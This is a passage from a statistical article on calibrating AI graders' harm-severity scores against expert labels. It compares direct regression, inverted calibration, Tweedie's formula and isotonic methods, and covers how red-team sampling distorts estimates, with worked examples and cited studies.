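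According to *Polynomial Log-Marginals and Tweedie's Formula* (2025), the statistician Herbert Robbins credited the formula to Tweedie in 1956, but versions of it go back at least to 1926. Geneticists use it to correct the "winner's curse", the tendency of the most striking effects in a study to be overestimated. *Review and further developments in statistical corrections for Winner's Curse* stresses its main advantage, that it doesn't require knowing the distribution of the true values. One of the corrections that Pettersson and colleagues applied to satellite wealth maps is also based on it.

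Scores that follow a bell curve thin out faster and faster away from the average, at a rate that makes the formula remove the same fraction of every score's distance from it. This is direct regression. In *Shrink Responsibly*, a review of shrinkage methods in economics, Hull and Kolesár (2026) note that the bell curve is the only distribution for which the log of f has the shape this requires. For other distributions, the correct conversion is generally a curve.

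Suppose severity has an exponential distribution with mean 1, so outputs become 63% rarer with each extra point of severity, and the grader's noise has a standard deviation of 1. The grader's correlation with true severity is 0.71, about the same as before. How severe should the developer expect an output with a score of 8 to be?

- The direct line is 1 + 0.5 × (S − 1), which gives 4.5.
- Inverted calibration gives 8, because an output of severity t gets an average score of t.
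- Tweedie's formula gives 7. Of 100,000 outputs, about 95 score between 7 and 8 and about 35 score between 8 and 9. The log of f therefore falls by 1 per point. Multiplying by the noise variance, also 1, gives a correction of one point.

The exact answer for this case appears in Plancade, Rozenholc and Lund (2012), in *Generalization of the normal-exponential model*, where the problem is to remove background noise from measurements of gene activity:

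average t = x + φ(x) ÷ Φ(x), with x = S − 1

Here φ(x) is the height of the standard bell curve at x, and Φ(x) is the area under the curve to the left of x. For high scores, the second term is practically zero.

| Grader score | Outputs scoring higher | Direct line | Correct average | Inverted calibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 46% | 1.0 | 0.8 | 1 |
| 2 | 21% | 1.5 | 1.3 | 2 |
| 4 | 3.0% | 2.5 | 3.0 | 4 |
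| 6 | 0.4% | 3.5 | 5.0 | 6 |
| 8 | 0.06% | 4.5 | 7.0 | 8 |

For the 91% of outputs that score between −1 and 4, the straight line is within about half a point of the correct average. A developer who checked the fit on 400 random labels would probably see nothing wrong, because on average only 0.2 of them would be above 8. A line fitted to ordinary cases can therefore shrink extreme ones much more than the data warrant.

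The long tail also makes inverted calibration less harmful. With a cutoff of 4, again 3 standard deviations above average, 183 of 10,000 outputs are truly severe. Inverted calibration gives 302, or 1.6 times as many, compared with 13 times as many under the bell curve. The direct line gives 15. Even the correct averages give only 111, because they leave out the spread around each average. Matching the mean and standard deviation, which was exact under the bell curve, now gives 87. Matching all the quantiles would still give the right count, if the developer knew them.

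With still longer tails, inverted calibration comes close to the correct answer for extreme scores. *Horseshoe Priors for Spatial Small Area Estimation* (2026) analyses a case in which the frequency of high scores S falls roughly as 1/S². With a noise variance of 1, the correction is then about 2/S, which is 0.25 points at a score of 8 and 0.125 at 16. *The Horseshoe+ Estimator of Ultra-Sparse Signals* (2015) and *Horseshoe-Type Shrinkage from Ratio-Generated Priors* (2026) also find that the correction approaches zero as values grow when the tail is this heavy.

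There is still a good case for the straight direct line, because Hull and Kolesár show that it has the smallest mean squared error of any straight line, whatever the shape of the distribution. In the exponential example that error is 0.5, half that of inverted calibration. Their formula also implies that inverted calibration is more accurate for outputs more than 1.73 standard deviations from the average, which are the most severe 6.5% in the exponential example. In their data on the effectiveness of schools in Charlotte, North Carolina, more flexible curves brought minimal gains, though school quality may not have as long a tail as chatbot harm.

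Tweedie's formula is also sensitive to the shape of the grader's noise. Suppose the grader in the exponential example misreads one random output in 1,000, perhaps taking a quoted threat for a real one, and gives it a 9. Of 10,000 outputs, about 5.5 score above 8 without being misread, and their average true severity is 8. Adding the ten misread outputs, whose average true severity is 1, lowers the group's average to 3.5. The original direct line would give these outputs 5 on average, which is too high but much closer than inverted calibration's 9. Hull and Kolesár warn that flexible methods can work poorly when the noise does not follow a bell curve, and straight-line shrinkage does not depend on that assumption.

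A developer who wants to use the formula anyway has plenty of grader scores for estimating f. But *An Old Look at Empirical Bayes* (2026) cautions that a generic smooth curve fitted to the scores may not correspond to any possible distribution of true values, in which case the result isn't a valid average. The developer also needs to estimate the noise variance. The gene-activity chips that Plancade and colleagues studied include control probes that should detect nothing, so the readings from those probes are pure noise. Grading outputs that experts know to be harmless would be roughly equivalent, if the grader is equally noisy on harmful ones.

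Plancade and colleagues also found that the real signals had a heavier tail than the exponential. Their more flexible model fitted much better, but it did not improve the chips' ability to detect differences between samples. A better-fitting tail might likewise do little to help a developer who only wants to compare two chatbots.

### Where the scale runs out

Isotonic calibration does not assume a linear relationship between grader scores and expert labels. To fit it, the developer sorts the calibration sample by grader score, merges neighbouring outputs wherever the labels fall as the scores rise, and gives each merged block its average label. No estimate can therefore exceed the average label in the top block.

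In the made-up sample of eight outputs, the two highest grader scores were 7 (output H, label 8) and 9 (output G, label 6). The label falls as the score rises, so the two outputs form one block with an average label of 7. Any new grader score of 7 or more, even a 10, therefore becomes a calibrated score of 7. Direct regression would turn that 10 into 7.3, and inverted calibration would turn it into 11.5, which is off the scale.

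The ceiling does little harm when the goal is to estimate an average. Landesberg and Narayan (2025), in *Causal Judge Evaluation*, chose isotonic calibration partly because it "avoids extrapolation" and keeps the average estimate equal to the average label. They tested five chatbot configurations on 4,961 prompts, using GPT-5's labels in place of expert labels. With labels on 5% of the prompts, their method ranked pairs of configurations correctly 99% of the time. They note that isotonic regression tends to reduce the spread of the estimates, which is a drawback when counting severe cases.

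The scale itself can add to the compression, as the maximum score of 5 did in the hospital study. After Bassett and colleagues fitted a separate isotonic function for each of their three jury models and each of four types of score, the jury models' scores agreed much more closely. Some of that agreement may come from the functions squeezing the scores into a smaller range.

A grader can also lose information before calibration by giving its top score to outputs of different severity. Suppose it gives a 10, the top score, to 60 outputs, of which experts would label 20 a 9 and 40 a 6. Any conversion that uses only the score must give all 60 the same estimate. With a cutoff of 8 for severe outputs, converting the score to their average label of 7 finds none of them severe, while converting it to 9 finds all 60 severe. Inverted calibration can't give a good estimate either, because a score of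 10 no longer corresponds to a single severity.

The developer could still recover the count. If experts graded a random sample of the 60 and found that a third were above the cutoff, adding up that one-third probability across all 60 would give 20. But the scores don't show which 20. To find them, the developer would need something new, such as a rubric that separates the worst cases or an expert who reads all 60.

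The top of the scale limits expert grades too. When an output's true severity is 10, the maximum, an expert can only err downwards, so the errors no longer average zero. The reliability correction for inverted calibration assumes that errors average zero, so it is least trustworthy for the most severe outputs.

All these methods also need severe cases in the labeled sample. If one output in 1,000 is severe, a random sample of 200 has about an 82% chance (0.999^200) of including none. The top isotonic block then contains only milder outputs, so no isotonic estimate can reach the severe range. A straight line can reach it, but only by extending the trend from milder outputs. If the sample includes one severe case, that output may form the top block alone, and the ceiling then depends on a single expert's label. With 400 labels, the chance of having no severe case is still 67%. The developer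 would need about 3,000 labels for a 95% chance of including at least one.

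## How the expert-graded sample was chosen

A random sample needs many labels to include even one very severe output, so developers often choose deliberately which outputs the experts grade. This is the strongest argument for inverted calibration. When severe outputs are far more common in the calibration sample than in use, direct regression overestimates severity in use. Inverted calibration does not depend on how common severe outputs are, so the same line can work for both the sample and use.

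### Selecting by score or by severity

Suppose the developer divides the grader's scale into ten bands and sends the experts 40 random outputs from each. High scores are then much more common in the sample than in use. But the sampled outputs with a score of 8 are still a random draw from all outputs with that score, so their average label should be the same as in use. Direct regression estimates the average label at each score, so selecting by score doesn't bias it, as long as a straight line fits the data.

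If the developer could select outputs by true severity, the sampled outputs of severity 8 would be a random draw from all outputs of that severity, and the grader's average score for them would be the same as without selection. Inverted calibration depends on that average, so selecting by true severity would not bias it.

Selecting outputs by severity distorts the line that predicts the expert label from the grader's score. Adding severe outputs to the sample raises the average label at every score, because a smaller share of the outputs at that score are mild ones that the grader overrated. Selecting outputs by score distorts the line that predicts the score from the label. Adding high-scoring outputs makes the grader look better at recognising severe cases, because the severe outputs it underrated rarely get into the sample.

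The table uses the earlier bell-curve example, with a correlation of 0.7 and an output that scores 2.1. Selection doubles the standard deviation of either the scores or the true severities and does not change the averages.

| How the developer chose the sample | Direct estimate | Inverted estimate |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 1.47 | 3.00 |
| By grader score | 1.47 | 1.85 |
| By true severity | 2.38 | 3.00 |

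Selecting cases by severity raises the direct estimate well above the correct average of 1.47. The more spread out the selected severities are, the closer the direct estimate gets to the inverted estimate of 3.

Sundberg (2005), in *Small sample bias and selection bias effects in multivariate calibration*, measured this effect in data on 344 Danish pigs. Dissection gave the percentage of lean meat in each carcass, and a quicker method predicted it with a formula from the carcass's weight and ten measurements of fat and muscle. Sundberg repeatedly fitted the formula to samples drawn from the leanest and fattest pigs, then tested it on a random set of other pigs. A difference of 1 point between two predictions corresponded to a true difference of only about 0.8. Increasing the standard deviation of lean meat in the sample by 30% was enough to cause this error, and increasing it by 50% made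 the error only slightly worse.

Cross-validation, which tests a formula on cases left out of the fitting, did not reveal the problem, because the left-out pigs came from the same selected sample. A developer who checks a calibration only against other red-team outputs would miss the error for the same reason.

Selecting by score is easier to arrange because the grader has already scored everything. In *Calibrate-Extrapolate*, a paper on using a ready-made classifier to estimate how common something is, Wu and Resnick (2024) recommend selecting by score when one class is rare. They warn against using such a sample directly to work out how the classifier scores each class. But the developer knows the sampling rates, and can correct for the selection by giving more weight to outputs from under-sampled score bands. This restores the original mix and so recovers the inverted line.

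Some samples fit neither case, such as the hospital records that Bassett and colleagues chose because their diagnoses conflicted. If the AI jury makes different errors on such records than on others, the selection could distort both regression lines.

### Natural and controlled calibration

Statisticians call calibration "natural" when the true values in the sample arise in the same way as future ones will, and "controlled" when the experimenter chooses them in advance. Muhammad (1987), in *Linear Statistical Calibration*, takes these terms from a 1975 book by Aitchison and Dunsmore. In 1982, Brown called the natural kind "random calibration".

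Muhammad gives an antibiotic test as one example of the controlled kind. A laboratory prepares known concentrations of a drug and measures how wide an area each one clears in an infected medium. It can then infer an unknown concentration from the width of the cleared area. The laboratory's choice of concentrations gives no information about which ones patients will have, so the average concentration at a given width applies only to that experiment.

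Sundberg (1999), in *Multivariate Calibration*, treats controlled calibration as estimation and natural calibration as prediction, which suggests using inverted calibration for the first and direct regression for the second. But *Exact Mean Squared Error Comparisons of the Inverse and Classical Estimators* (1996) proves that neither method always has the smaller mean squared error in controlled experiments, at least when each true value produces several different readings.

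AI developers use samples of both kinds, and some in between:

- A random sample of production traffic is natural calibration. Both lines describe the traffic correctly.
- Outputs that the grader flagged are a sample selected by score. Direct regression works for scores in the flagged range if the experts grade a random selection at each score. The sample contains no information about outputs below the flagging threshold.
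- A red-team set, for which testers deliberately try to provoke harmful outputs, is closest to controlled calibration. Direct regression needs a correction before the developer applies it to ordinary traffic.

Red-teamers have less control than a chemist, since an attempt to provoke a severe output may produce a mild one. The developer should therefore use the experts' labels rather than the severity the red-teamers intended. Blas Achic, Sandoval and Yoshida (2008), in *Homoscedastic controlled calibration model*, simulated experiments in which the true values differed randomly from their targets. The usual confidence intervals, which don't account for these differences, were often too narrow.

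### A red-team sample applied to ordinary traffic

Suppose the developer's 400 expert-graded outputs come from a red-team exercise and 120 of them (30%) are severe, compared with 0.1% of outputs in ordinary traffic. For simplicity, suppose also that experts label every severe output 8 and every other output 2. In both settings, the grader gives a score of 9 to half of the severe outputs and 2.5% of the others.

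How severe is a new output that scores 9? In the red-team sample, 60 severe outputs and 7 mild ones have that score. Their average label is

(60 × 8 + 7 × 2) ÷ 67 = 7.4

A direct regression flexible enough to follow the average label at each score would therefore give 7.4.

Out of 100,000 ordinary outputs, 100 are severe and 99,900 are mild. About 2,500 of the mild outputs score 9, compared with 50 of the severe ones, so the average label among ordinary outputs that score 9 is only 2.1.

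Bayes' rule gives the same correction without counting outputs:

odds of being severe, given a 9 = odds before seeing the score × (50% ÷ 2.5%)

The score multiplies the odds by 20. In the red-team sample the odds start at 30 to 70 and rise to about 8.6 to 1, a 90% chance. In ordinary traffic they start at 1 to 999 and rise to about 1 to 50, a 2% chance.

Suppose that mild outputs score 3 on average and severe ones score 8. Inverted calibration uses the line through those two points to convert a score of 9 into a severity of 9.2, regardless of how common severe outputs are.

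| Share of outputs that are severe | Chance that a 9 is severe | Average label at a score of 9 | Inverted estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% (red-team sample) | 90% | 7.4 | 9.2 |
| 1% | 17% | 3.0 | 9.2 |
| 0.1% (ordinary traffic) | 2% | 2.1 | 9.2 |
| 0.01% | 0.2% | 2.0 | 9.2 |

The inverted line transfers perfectly, but its estimate for this output is seven points too high on average.

The transfer is useful for group averages. If a new chatbot's outputs had an average score of 3.5, the inverted line would give an average severity of 2.6. That is correct, because a tenth of the outputs would have to be severe to produce that average score. An uncorrected direct regression from the red-team sample would not be guaranteed to give the correct average.

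### Reweighting direct regression

The developer can also keep direct regression and reweight the sample to match ordinary traffic. Each output's weight is its severity level's share of ordinary traffic divided by that level's share of the sample. Severe outputs get a weight of 0.1 ÷ 30, or 0.0033, and mild ones get 99.9 ÷ 70, or 1.43. With these weights, the 67 outputs that scored 9 have an average label of 2.1, the same as under Bayes' rule.

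After reweighting, one mild output counts as much as 428 severe ones, so the result depends heavily on the seven mild outputs that scored 9. Seven out of 280 is consistent with a true rate from about 1% to 5%. An ordinary output with a score of 9 would have a 5% chance of being severe at the lower rate and a 1% chance at the higher rate. So a red-team sample intended for calibration needs plenty of mild outputs too.

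For straight lines, Muhammad derives a correction that requires only the average and variance of severity in use:

estimate = w × inverted estimate + (1 − w) × average severity in use

w = b²V ÷ (b²V + variance of the grader's error)

Here b is the slope of the line that predicts scores from severity, and V is the variance of severity in use. The weight w equals the squared correlation between scores and severity in use. In the bell-curve example, w is 0.49 and the average severity is 0, so the formula turns the inverted estimate of 3 into 1.47. That is the correct average even if the line came from the sample selected by severity.

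If the average and variance of severity are the same in use as in the sample, the formula gives direct regression. It gives inverted calibration only if V is infinite. Anyone who uses the inverted estimate for a single output is therefore assuming that severity in use has no limits, which Muhammad calls unrealistic. *A Statistical Perspective on Inverse and Inverse Regression Problems* describes a related Bayesian result.

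The developer could estimate the average and variance of severity from a random sample of expert labels in ordinary traffic. Muhammad points out that they can also be estimated from unlabelled readings. For a grader, the developer would estimate the variance of severity by subtracting the variance of the grader's error from the variance of its scores in traffic, then dividing by b². The average severity can be calculated similarly from the average score.

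This requires nothing extra, but it works poorly when severe outputs are rare. In the red-team example, severe outputs raise the average score in traffic by only 0.005 points. If the scores of mild outputs have a standard deviation of 2, a sample of 280 determines their average to within about 0.12 points, which is 24 times the increase from severe outputs. The developer would need another source for the base rate, which is often what they are trying to estimate.

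### When equal severity gets unequal scores

Inverted calibration and both corrections assume that the grader scores equally severe outputs the same way in both settings. This assumption can fail because a mild reply in a red-team set may be a refusal that discusses explosives, while a mild reply in ordinary traffic may be a recipe. If the grader tends to overrate the refusals, it will give fewer 9s to ordinary mild outputs than the sample suggests. If 0.25% of them get a 9 instead of 2.5%, an ordinary output with a 9 would have a 17% chance of being severe, not 2%. A new language or kind of harm could cause errors in either direction.

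Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, argue for inversion when AI graders give yes-or-no verdicts. They show that their correction stays unbiased when correct answers are more common in one dataset than in the other, while some alternatives become biased. Their result depends on the grader's verdict being related only to whether the answer is correct.

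In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) tested that condition by having AI judges mark two models' answers to exam questions. For each model, Fiedler subtracted the share of wrong answers marked correct from the share of correct answers marked correct. This difference is the equivalent of the slope b for yes-or-no grades. When Mistral Large judged the biology answers, the difference was 0.38 for Qwen 2.5 but 0.09 for Gemma 3. The second judge showed a similar gap, so one calibration could not fit both models.

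Gemma 3 was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 in biology, but Mistral Large's raw verdicts put Gemma 3 behind by 12.7 points. Correcting the verdicts with one calibration for both models widened that gap to 33 points. Calibrating each model separately gave a 95% interval from 64 points behind to 53 points ahead, too wide to be useful. In mathematics, the two models were practically tied and the judge's slopes for them were more alike, but the shared correction still put Gemma 3 behind by 8.9 points. Switching between two models that answer the same questions is a smaller change than moving from red-team prompts to ordinary traffic, so Fiedler's results are strong evidence against assuming that inversion will transfer.

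Direct regression can fail in the same circumstances. Landesberg and Narayan note that a new model can change the relation between scores and labels even if the prompts stay the same, for example by writing longer answers that the grader scores more highly. In their test, experts grade some of the new model's outputs, and the evaluator checks whether the calibrated scores are right on average. If they aren't, the evaluator should recalibrate or not report the model's absolute score. Calibrated scores could pass this test and still be too low for severe outputs and too high for mild ones, because the errors could cancel out.

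Wu and Resnick simulated both kinds of stability. They calibrated a classifier on one dataset of 20,000 items and estimated the share of positive items in another. They made one estimate by assuming that the labels at each score stay the same, as in direct regression, and another by assuming that the scores for each label stay the same, as in inverted calibration.

| What really stayed the same | Classifier | True share | Estimate if labels at each score are stable | Estimate if scores for each label are stable |
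|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scores for each label | Strong | 60.0% | 52.6% | 60.2% |
| Scores for each label | Weak | 60.0% | 23.9% | 60.5% |
| Labels at each score | Strong | 59.7% | 58.2% | 63.1% |
| Labels at each score | Weak | 33.4% | 33.3% | 98.0% |

A wrong assumption about what is stable causes serious errors only with the weak classifier. It makes direct estimates change too little between datasets and inverted estimates change too much. A developer who is unsure what is stable is therefore safer with a better grader.

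Wu and Resnick suggest choosing between the assumptions by asking what causes what. A disease causes its symptoms, so the symptoms of each case can stay the same while the disease becomes more common. With toxic comments, the words cause readers to find a comment toxic, which is a reason to expect the same words to keep getting the same label instead. Experts who grade chatbot outputs also judge the words. Even so, direct regression may not transfer. If real threats and quoted threats both score 8, but experts rate quoted threats as less severe, the average label at 8 will fall as quoted threats become more common.

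Their own data favour the direct type of estimate. They had crowdworkers label 3,460 comments on news stories from August 2021, then estimated the share of toxic comments on Reddit, Twitter and YouTube for each week of 2022. Late in the year, Twitter appeared more toxic than Reddit under one assumption and less toxic under the other. In May 2022 the classifier, Perspective, began giving many comments much lower scores. When the researchers recalibrated the new version on the old labelled comments, the direct type of estimate changed little, while the inverted type fell sharply. A sudden, lasting drop in toxicity that week is unlikely, though nobody labelled the later comments to check.

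Wu and Resnick propose a similar comparison using two different graders, in which a developer calibrates both on the same labels and makes both types of estimate with each. If the graders' estimates agree under only one of the assumptions, that assumption is more plausible. But two graders that make the same mistakes could still agree on a wrong estimate.

Expert labels from ordinary traffic would give a more direct test, because they show which of the two relations has changed. But *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026), an audit of AI judges across eight domains, argues that evaluators should compare any check that uses new labels with using those labels to recalibrate. A developer who can get 400 labels from ordinary traffic may do better to refit direct regression on them than to test whether the red-team calibration still holds.

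## Simulations and data where the true value is known

In a simulation the researcher chooses the true values, so the error in each estimate is known exactly. Statisticians have used simulations to argue about direct regression and inverted calibration since the 1960s. Much of their disagreement comes from measuring error at different distances from the average and assuming instruments of different precision.

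### The dispute from 1939 to 1982

The inverted calibration that Eisenhart proposed in *The Interpretation of Certain Regression Methods* (1939) suits a laboratory that fixes the true values in advance. All the random error is then in the readings, and a least-squares line that predicts the readings from the true values allows for that error.

In Krutchkoff's 1967 simulations, direct regression had the smaller mean squared error at every true value. Krutchkoff recommended it again in 1969, based on simulations of items outside the range of the calibration sample.

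*On the Choice of Regression in Linear Calibration* (1970) showed algebraically that the 1967 result holds only for small samples, and that direct regression loses some of its advantage when the same item has several readings. According to Parker and colleagues, Berkson (1969) and Halperin (1970) showed that in large samples, direct regression has the smaller error only if the true value lies in a small interval around the calibration average.

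The interval in which direct regression has the smaller error is narrower for more precise instruments. Its boundary is √(1 + 1/r²) standard deviations from the average, as in the bell-curve example, and in large samples this holds for any mix of calibration values. For a nearly perfect instrument, the boundary is at 1.41 standard deviations. If the calibration values are evenly spaced over a range, direct regression then has the smaller error in the middle 82% of the range, and inverted calibration has it at both ends. At a correlation of 0.7, the boundary is at 1.74 standard deviations, just past the ends of the range, so direct regression has the smaller error throughout the range. Krutchkoff's critics therefore had a stronger case for laboratory instruments than they would have had for a noisy grader.

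Williams argued in 1969 that mean squared error could not settle the question. Inverted calibration divides by an estimated slope. If the errors follow a bell curve, so does the estimated slope, which therefore has some chance of falling very close to zero and producing an enormous estimate. Such estimates are rare, but their squared errors are so large that the method's mean squared error is infinite.

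Avenhaus, Höpfinger and Jewell (1980), in *Approaches to Inverse Linear Regression*, describe a second result of Williams's. Even if the statistician knows the noise level and the sign of the slope, the only unbiased estimator has infinite variance. Williams therefore saw little merit in the finite variance of Krutchkoff's method. Giving every output the average severity, without using the grader's scores, also has a finite mean squared error. Avenhaus and colleagues reply that Bayesian estimates are usually biased, so the lack of an unbiased estimator with finite variance doesn't matter to a Bayesian.

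In practice, the infinite variance matters only if the estimated slope could plausibly be near zero. With 400 random labels and a correlation of 0.7, the true slope is about 20 standard errors from zero (a standard error is the typical size of an estimate's random error), so the developer will never see an estimated slope near zero. For the true slope to be ten standard errors from zero, the developer needs about 110 labels at a correlation of 0.7, about 300 at 0.5, and about 1,000 at 0.3.

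### Intervals instead of single estimates

Williams recommended reporting confidence limits, but these can fail too. Avenhaus and colleagues reproduce an example from Hoadley (1970) with nine calibration points and a new item whose inverted estimate is one standard deviation from the average. If the correlation in the sample is above about 0.67, the 95% limits enclose an ordinary interval. Between 0.65 and 0.67, they exclude one interval but allow every value below and above it. Below 0.65, they exclude no values. With 400 labels, the limits fail in these ways only if the correlation is under 0.1.

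It also matters what the 95% refers to. If the grader with a correlation of 0.7 scores an output 2.1 standard deviations above average, and the calibration sample is large, the 95% interval runs from 1.0 to 5.0 standard deviations above average with inverted calibration and from 0.1 to 2.9 with direct regression.

| Group of outputs | Direct interval contains the true severity | Inverted interval contains the true severity |
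|---|---|---|
| Outputs that score 2.1 | 95% | 74% |
| Outputs whose true severity is 3 | 40% | 95% |

The direct interval is right for someone who has a flagged output and wants to know how severe it is. But for most outputs whose true severity is 3, the interval will end below 3. A developer who reports only direct intervals will therefore understate most of the severe cases, even though 95% of all the intervals contain the true value.

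### What to assume about the next item

Hoadley also asked what someone should believe about a new item after seeing its reading. The answer depends on the prior, the distribution of values that seemed plausible before the reading. If the prior is a particular t distribution centred on the calibration average, the posterior mean is exactly the direct estimate. A t distribution resembles a bell curve with longer tails.

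*A Statistical Perspective on Inverse and Inverse Regression Problems* calls the prior somewhat unusual and explains that Hoadley had to choose it to justify the direct estimate. With 400 labels, though, the prior is practically a bell curve with the same average and spread as the calibration sample. Using it amounts to assuming that the new output comes from the same mix of outputs as the sample.

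Hunter and Lamboy reached the opposite conclusion in 1981. According to Rivers and Boone, the 1981 analysis treated every possible value of the new item's expected reading as equally plausible in advance, and its posterior distribution centres on the inverted estimate. The two Bayesian analyses differ mainly in what they assume about the new item before it is measured.

Avenhaus and colleagues give an example that is closer to grading than to laboratory work. A pollster wants to know families' incomes, but few families will disclose them, while more will say what they spend on housing. The pollster can calibrate spending against income using the families that answer both questions, and a census may show how incomes are distributed. A developer calibrating a grader has cases with both grader scores and expert labels, but rarely has comparable data on how severity is distributed.

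Rivers and Boone report that Lwin and Maritz favoured direct regression in *An Analysis of the Linear-Calibration Controversy from the Perspective of Compound Estimation* (1982). Compound estimation means estimating many unknown values at once and judging the method by its total error. A developer with 99,600 unlabelled outputs faces this kind of problem, but a small total error can hide large errors on the few severe outputs.

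Later work did not end the argument, and Jensen and Ramirez (2013) still describe it as unresolved. Toutenburg and Shalabh showed that when errors are small, the methods have the same error to a first approximation. They also found that an earlier paper had reached wrong conclusions because its formula for the error of direct regression was mistaken. Centner and colleagues supported direct regression with a proof, simulations and two practical examples, and found that its advantage grows as the measurements become less precise.

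### The NASA and Virginia Tech simulations

Parker and colleagues took up the question because many people at NASA were using direct regression without considering the consequences. They derived an approximate bias for each method, where bias means the average estimate minus the true value x:

bias of inverted calibration = (x − average) × σ² ÷ (β² × Sxx)

bias of direct regression = −(x − average) ÷ (1 + β² × Sxx ÷ ((n − 1) × σ²))

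Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise, β is the slope, n is the number of calibration points, and Sxx is the sum of their squared distances from the average.

Inverted calibration overshoots slightly, and direct regression shrinks. Adding calibration points increases Sxx, which reduces the overshoot. More calibration points don't reduce the shrinkage, because the second formula divides Sxx by n − 1, which stays about the same as the sample grows. In a large sample, the second formula gives an estimated distance from the average of r² times the true distance.

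In their simulations, Parker and colleagues used true values from −1 to 1, a slope of 1, and five ways of placing the calibration points. For most results, they simulated 1,000 calibrations and used each for 100 sets of new readings. They measured the width of the 95% intervals.

At a noise level of 0.1, the methods were nearly equal. With two calibration points at each of −1, 0 and 1, the intervals at the ends of the range were 0.62 wide for both methods. The next table gives these widths for a noise level of 0.5. The correlations in the table are those that the noise level implies for each set of calibration points.

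| Calibration points | Correlation | Inverted calibration | Direct regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| One at each end, four in the middle | 0.76 | 16.9 and 20.3 | 2.8 |
| Two at each end, two in the middle | 0.85 | 6.5 | 2.9 |
| Three at each end | 0.89 | 3.2 | 2.8 |
| Five at each end | 0.89 | 2.5 | 2.2 |
| Ten at each end | 0.89 | 2.2 | 2.0 |

The comparison of 6.5 with 2.9 is less decisive than it looks because the 6.5 is unstable. When Parker and colleagues repeated that design with 100,000 calibrations, the average width was 9.0 at one end of the range and 22.9 at the other, even though the design is symmetrical. Direct regression again gave 2.9 at both ends.

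This is an example of the infinite variance Williams described. With those six points, the true slope is only four standard errors from zero. About 3 in 100,000 estimated slopes have the wrong sign, and a few others are close enough to zero to give enormous intervals. The average width depends on how many of these enormous intervals the simulation happens to include.

In large samples the difference is much smaller. The inverted interval is then wider by a factor of 1/r, which is 1.12 for the last three designs and 1.43 for a grader with a correlation of 0.7. With ten points at each end, the simulated ratio was already 1.13. A developer with 400 labels and such a grader should expect a ratio of 1.43, not the much larger one from six points. The true values also covered a range of only 2, so with six points and this much noise, even the direct intervals were wider than that range.

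The bias tables in the paper evidently subtract the estimate from the true value, which makes them easy to misread. For noise of 0.5 and the six points in the second row, they list a bias of about −0.13 for inverted calibration and +0.17 for direct regression at a true value of 1, while the formulas give the opposite signs. The +0.17 therefore means that direct regression put the item at about 0.83. Someone who missed the reversed signs would conclude that direct regression exaggerates extreme values and inverted calibration shrinks them.

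The observed biases are closer in size to those given by the formulas once the signs are right. With ten points at each end, direct regression shrank the values by 18%, compared with 19% from the formula. Inverted calibration overshot by just over 1%, both as observed and according to the formula. The formulas are less accurate with six points.

In the second design, both methods' intervals contained the true value about 95% to 97% of the time. This does not contradict the 40% figure for direct intervals above, because the simulation tested only true values between −1 and 1. In that design, 1 is only 1.2 standard deviations from the average, so the simulation did not include the kind of rare cases that evaluators worry about.

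For these instruments, noise of 0.1 implies a correlation of about 0.99, and noise of 0.5 implies 0.76 to 0.89. In the essay data that Loukina and colleagues cite, two human markers' grades correlated at between 0.63 and 0.85. A grader that agreed with experts about as well as those markers agreed with each other would therefore be in or below the range where Parker and colleagues say inversion "breaks down". The methods perform almost equally well at low noise, but that is no guide to how they would compare in grading.

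A larger calibration sample can fix the slope, but it can't remove the noise in a new output's score. *A Statistical Perspective on Inverse and Inverse Regression Problems* points out that no method can converge on a single new item's true value, however large the calibration sample. In its example with count data, the uncertainty about one unknown value did not shrink even with a sample of 100,000.

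### Differences between groups

Averages over many outputs do not have this limit, because the noise cancels. Pettersson and colleagues use this in their work on satellite wealth maps. Dividing the predictions by the shrinkage factor k restores the full difference between two groups, although it makes each individual prediction noisier.

They tested this in a simulation with 51 true effects of aid, evenly spaced from −2 to 2. A neural network with random weights converted each simulated outcome into 100 numbers, which stood in for a satellite image. A second network learned to predict the outcome from those numbers and explained about half the variance. The researchers then estimated each effect from the predictions.

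| Method | Average error | Estimated effect per unit of true effect |
|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected predictions | 0.48 | 0.54 |
| Training with a penalty for bias | 0.37 | 0.64 |
| Prediction-powered inference | 0.19 | 0.99 |
| Inverted calibration | 0.05 | 1.01 |
| Tweedie's correction | 0.04 | 1.00 |

Prediction-powered inference uses new labels from the groups under study to correct their averages. Here it used labels for 10% of the cases, while the other methods used no new labels. The estimates from prediction-powered inference were nearly unbiased, so most of their error came from having few labels. The training penalty increased the network's loss when its predictions were biased in any fifth of the range of outcomes.

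The slope for inverted calibration differed from 1 by a statistically significant amount, but an error of less than 1% is too small to matter. The simulation also suited the method because the 100 numbers depended only on the outcome, so the prediction error could not depend on who had received aid.

The result for Tweedie's correction needs more caution. The paper's formula adds an adjustment based on how common each prediction is, then divides by k. The adjustment averages zero within each group, so only the division, which is the same as inverted calibration, can change a difference between groups. But the experiments set k to 1, so following the formula exactly would have left the error at the uncorrected 0.48. According to the appendix, the researchers estimated how common each value was from the training data, not separately for each group. They evidently tested a different version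 of the correction, so the 0.04 is not evidence for the formula as printed.

### When real groups differ

Pettersson and colleagues also used surveys from about 69,000 places in 30 African countries, with wealth on a scale from 0 to 100. Their model explained about 75% of the variance in wealth, and its predictions rose by 0.79 points for each point of true wealth. Training with the penalty raised that slope to 0.99 but made individual predictions less accurate, as also happens when the spread of graders' scores is corrected. The explained variance fell to between 67% and 70%.

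The researchers made 29 comparisons between places near one type of aid project and places elsewhere, and used survey results from both groups to check each predicted difference against the observed one. The average error was 0.69 points for uncorrected predictions and 0.57 for Tweedie's correction, which came closer in 20 of the 29 comparisons. Prediction-powered inference had an error of 0.73 with new labels for 10% of places, but was more accurate than Tweedie's correction when it had many more labels.

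These real differences had hardly shrunk before correction. The uncorrected differences were about 96% of the observed ones, whereas a k of 0.79 should have reduced them to 79%. Dividing by 0.79 would therefore have made them about 21% too large. Pettersson and colleagues write that both of their corrections brought the effects into line with the surveys, but for inverted calibration that is hard to reconcile with this arithmetic.

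A likely explanation is that the groups differed in ways visible from space. Places near projects and places elsewhere were often in different countries, and some were more urban. If the model can recognise a richer region, it pulls a village's estimate toward the average for that region rather than the average for Africa. The error then depends on the group, which violates an assumption of the proof.

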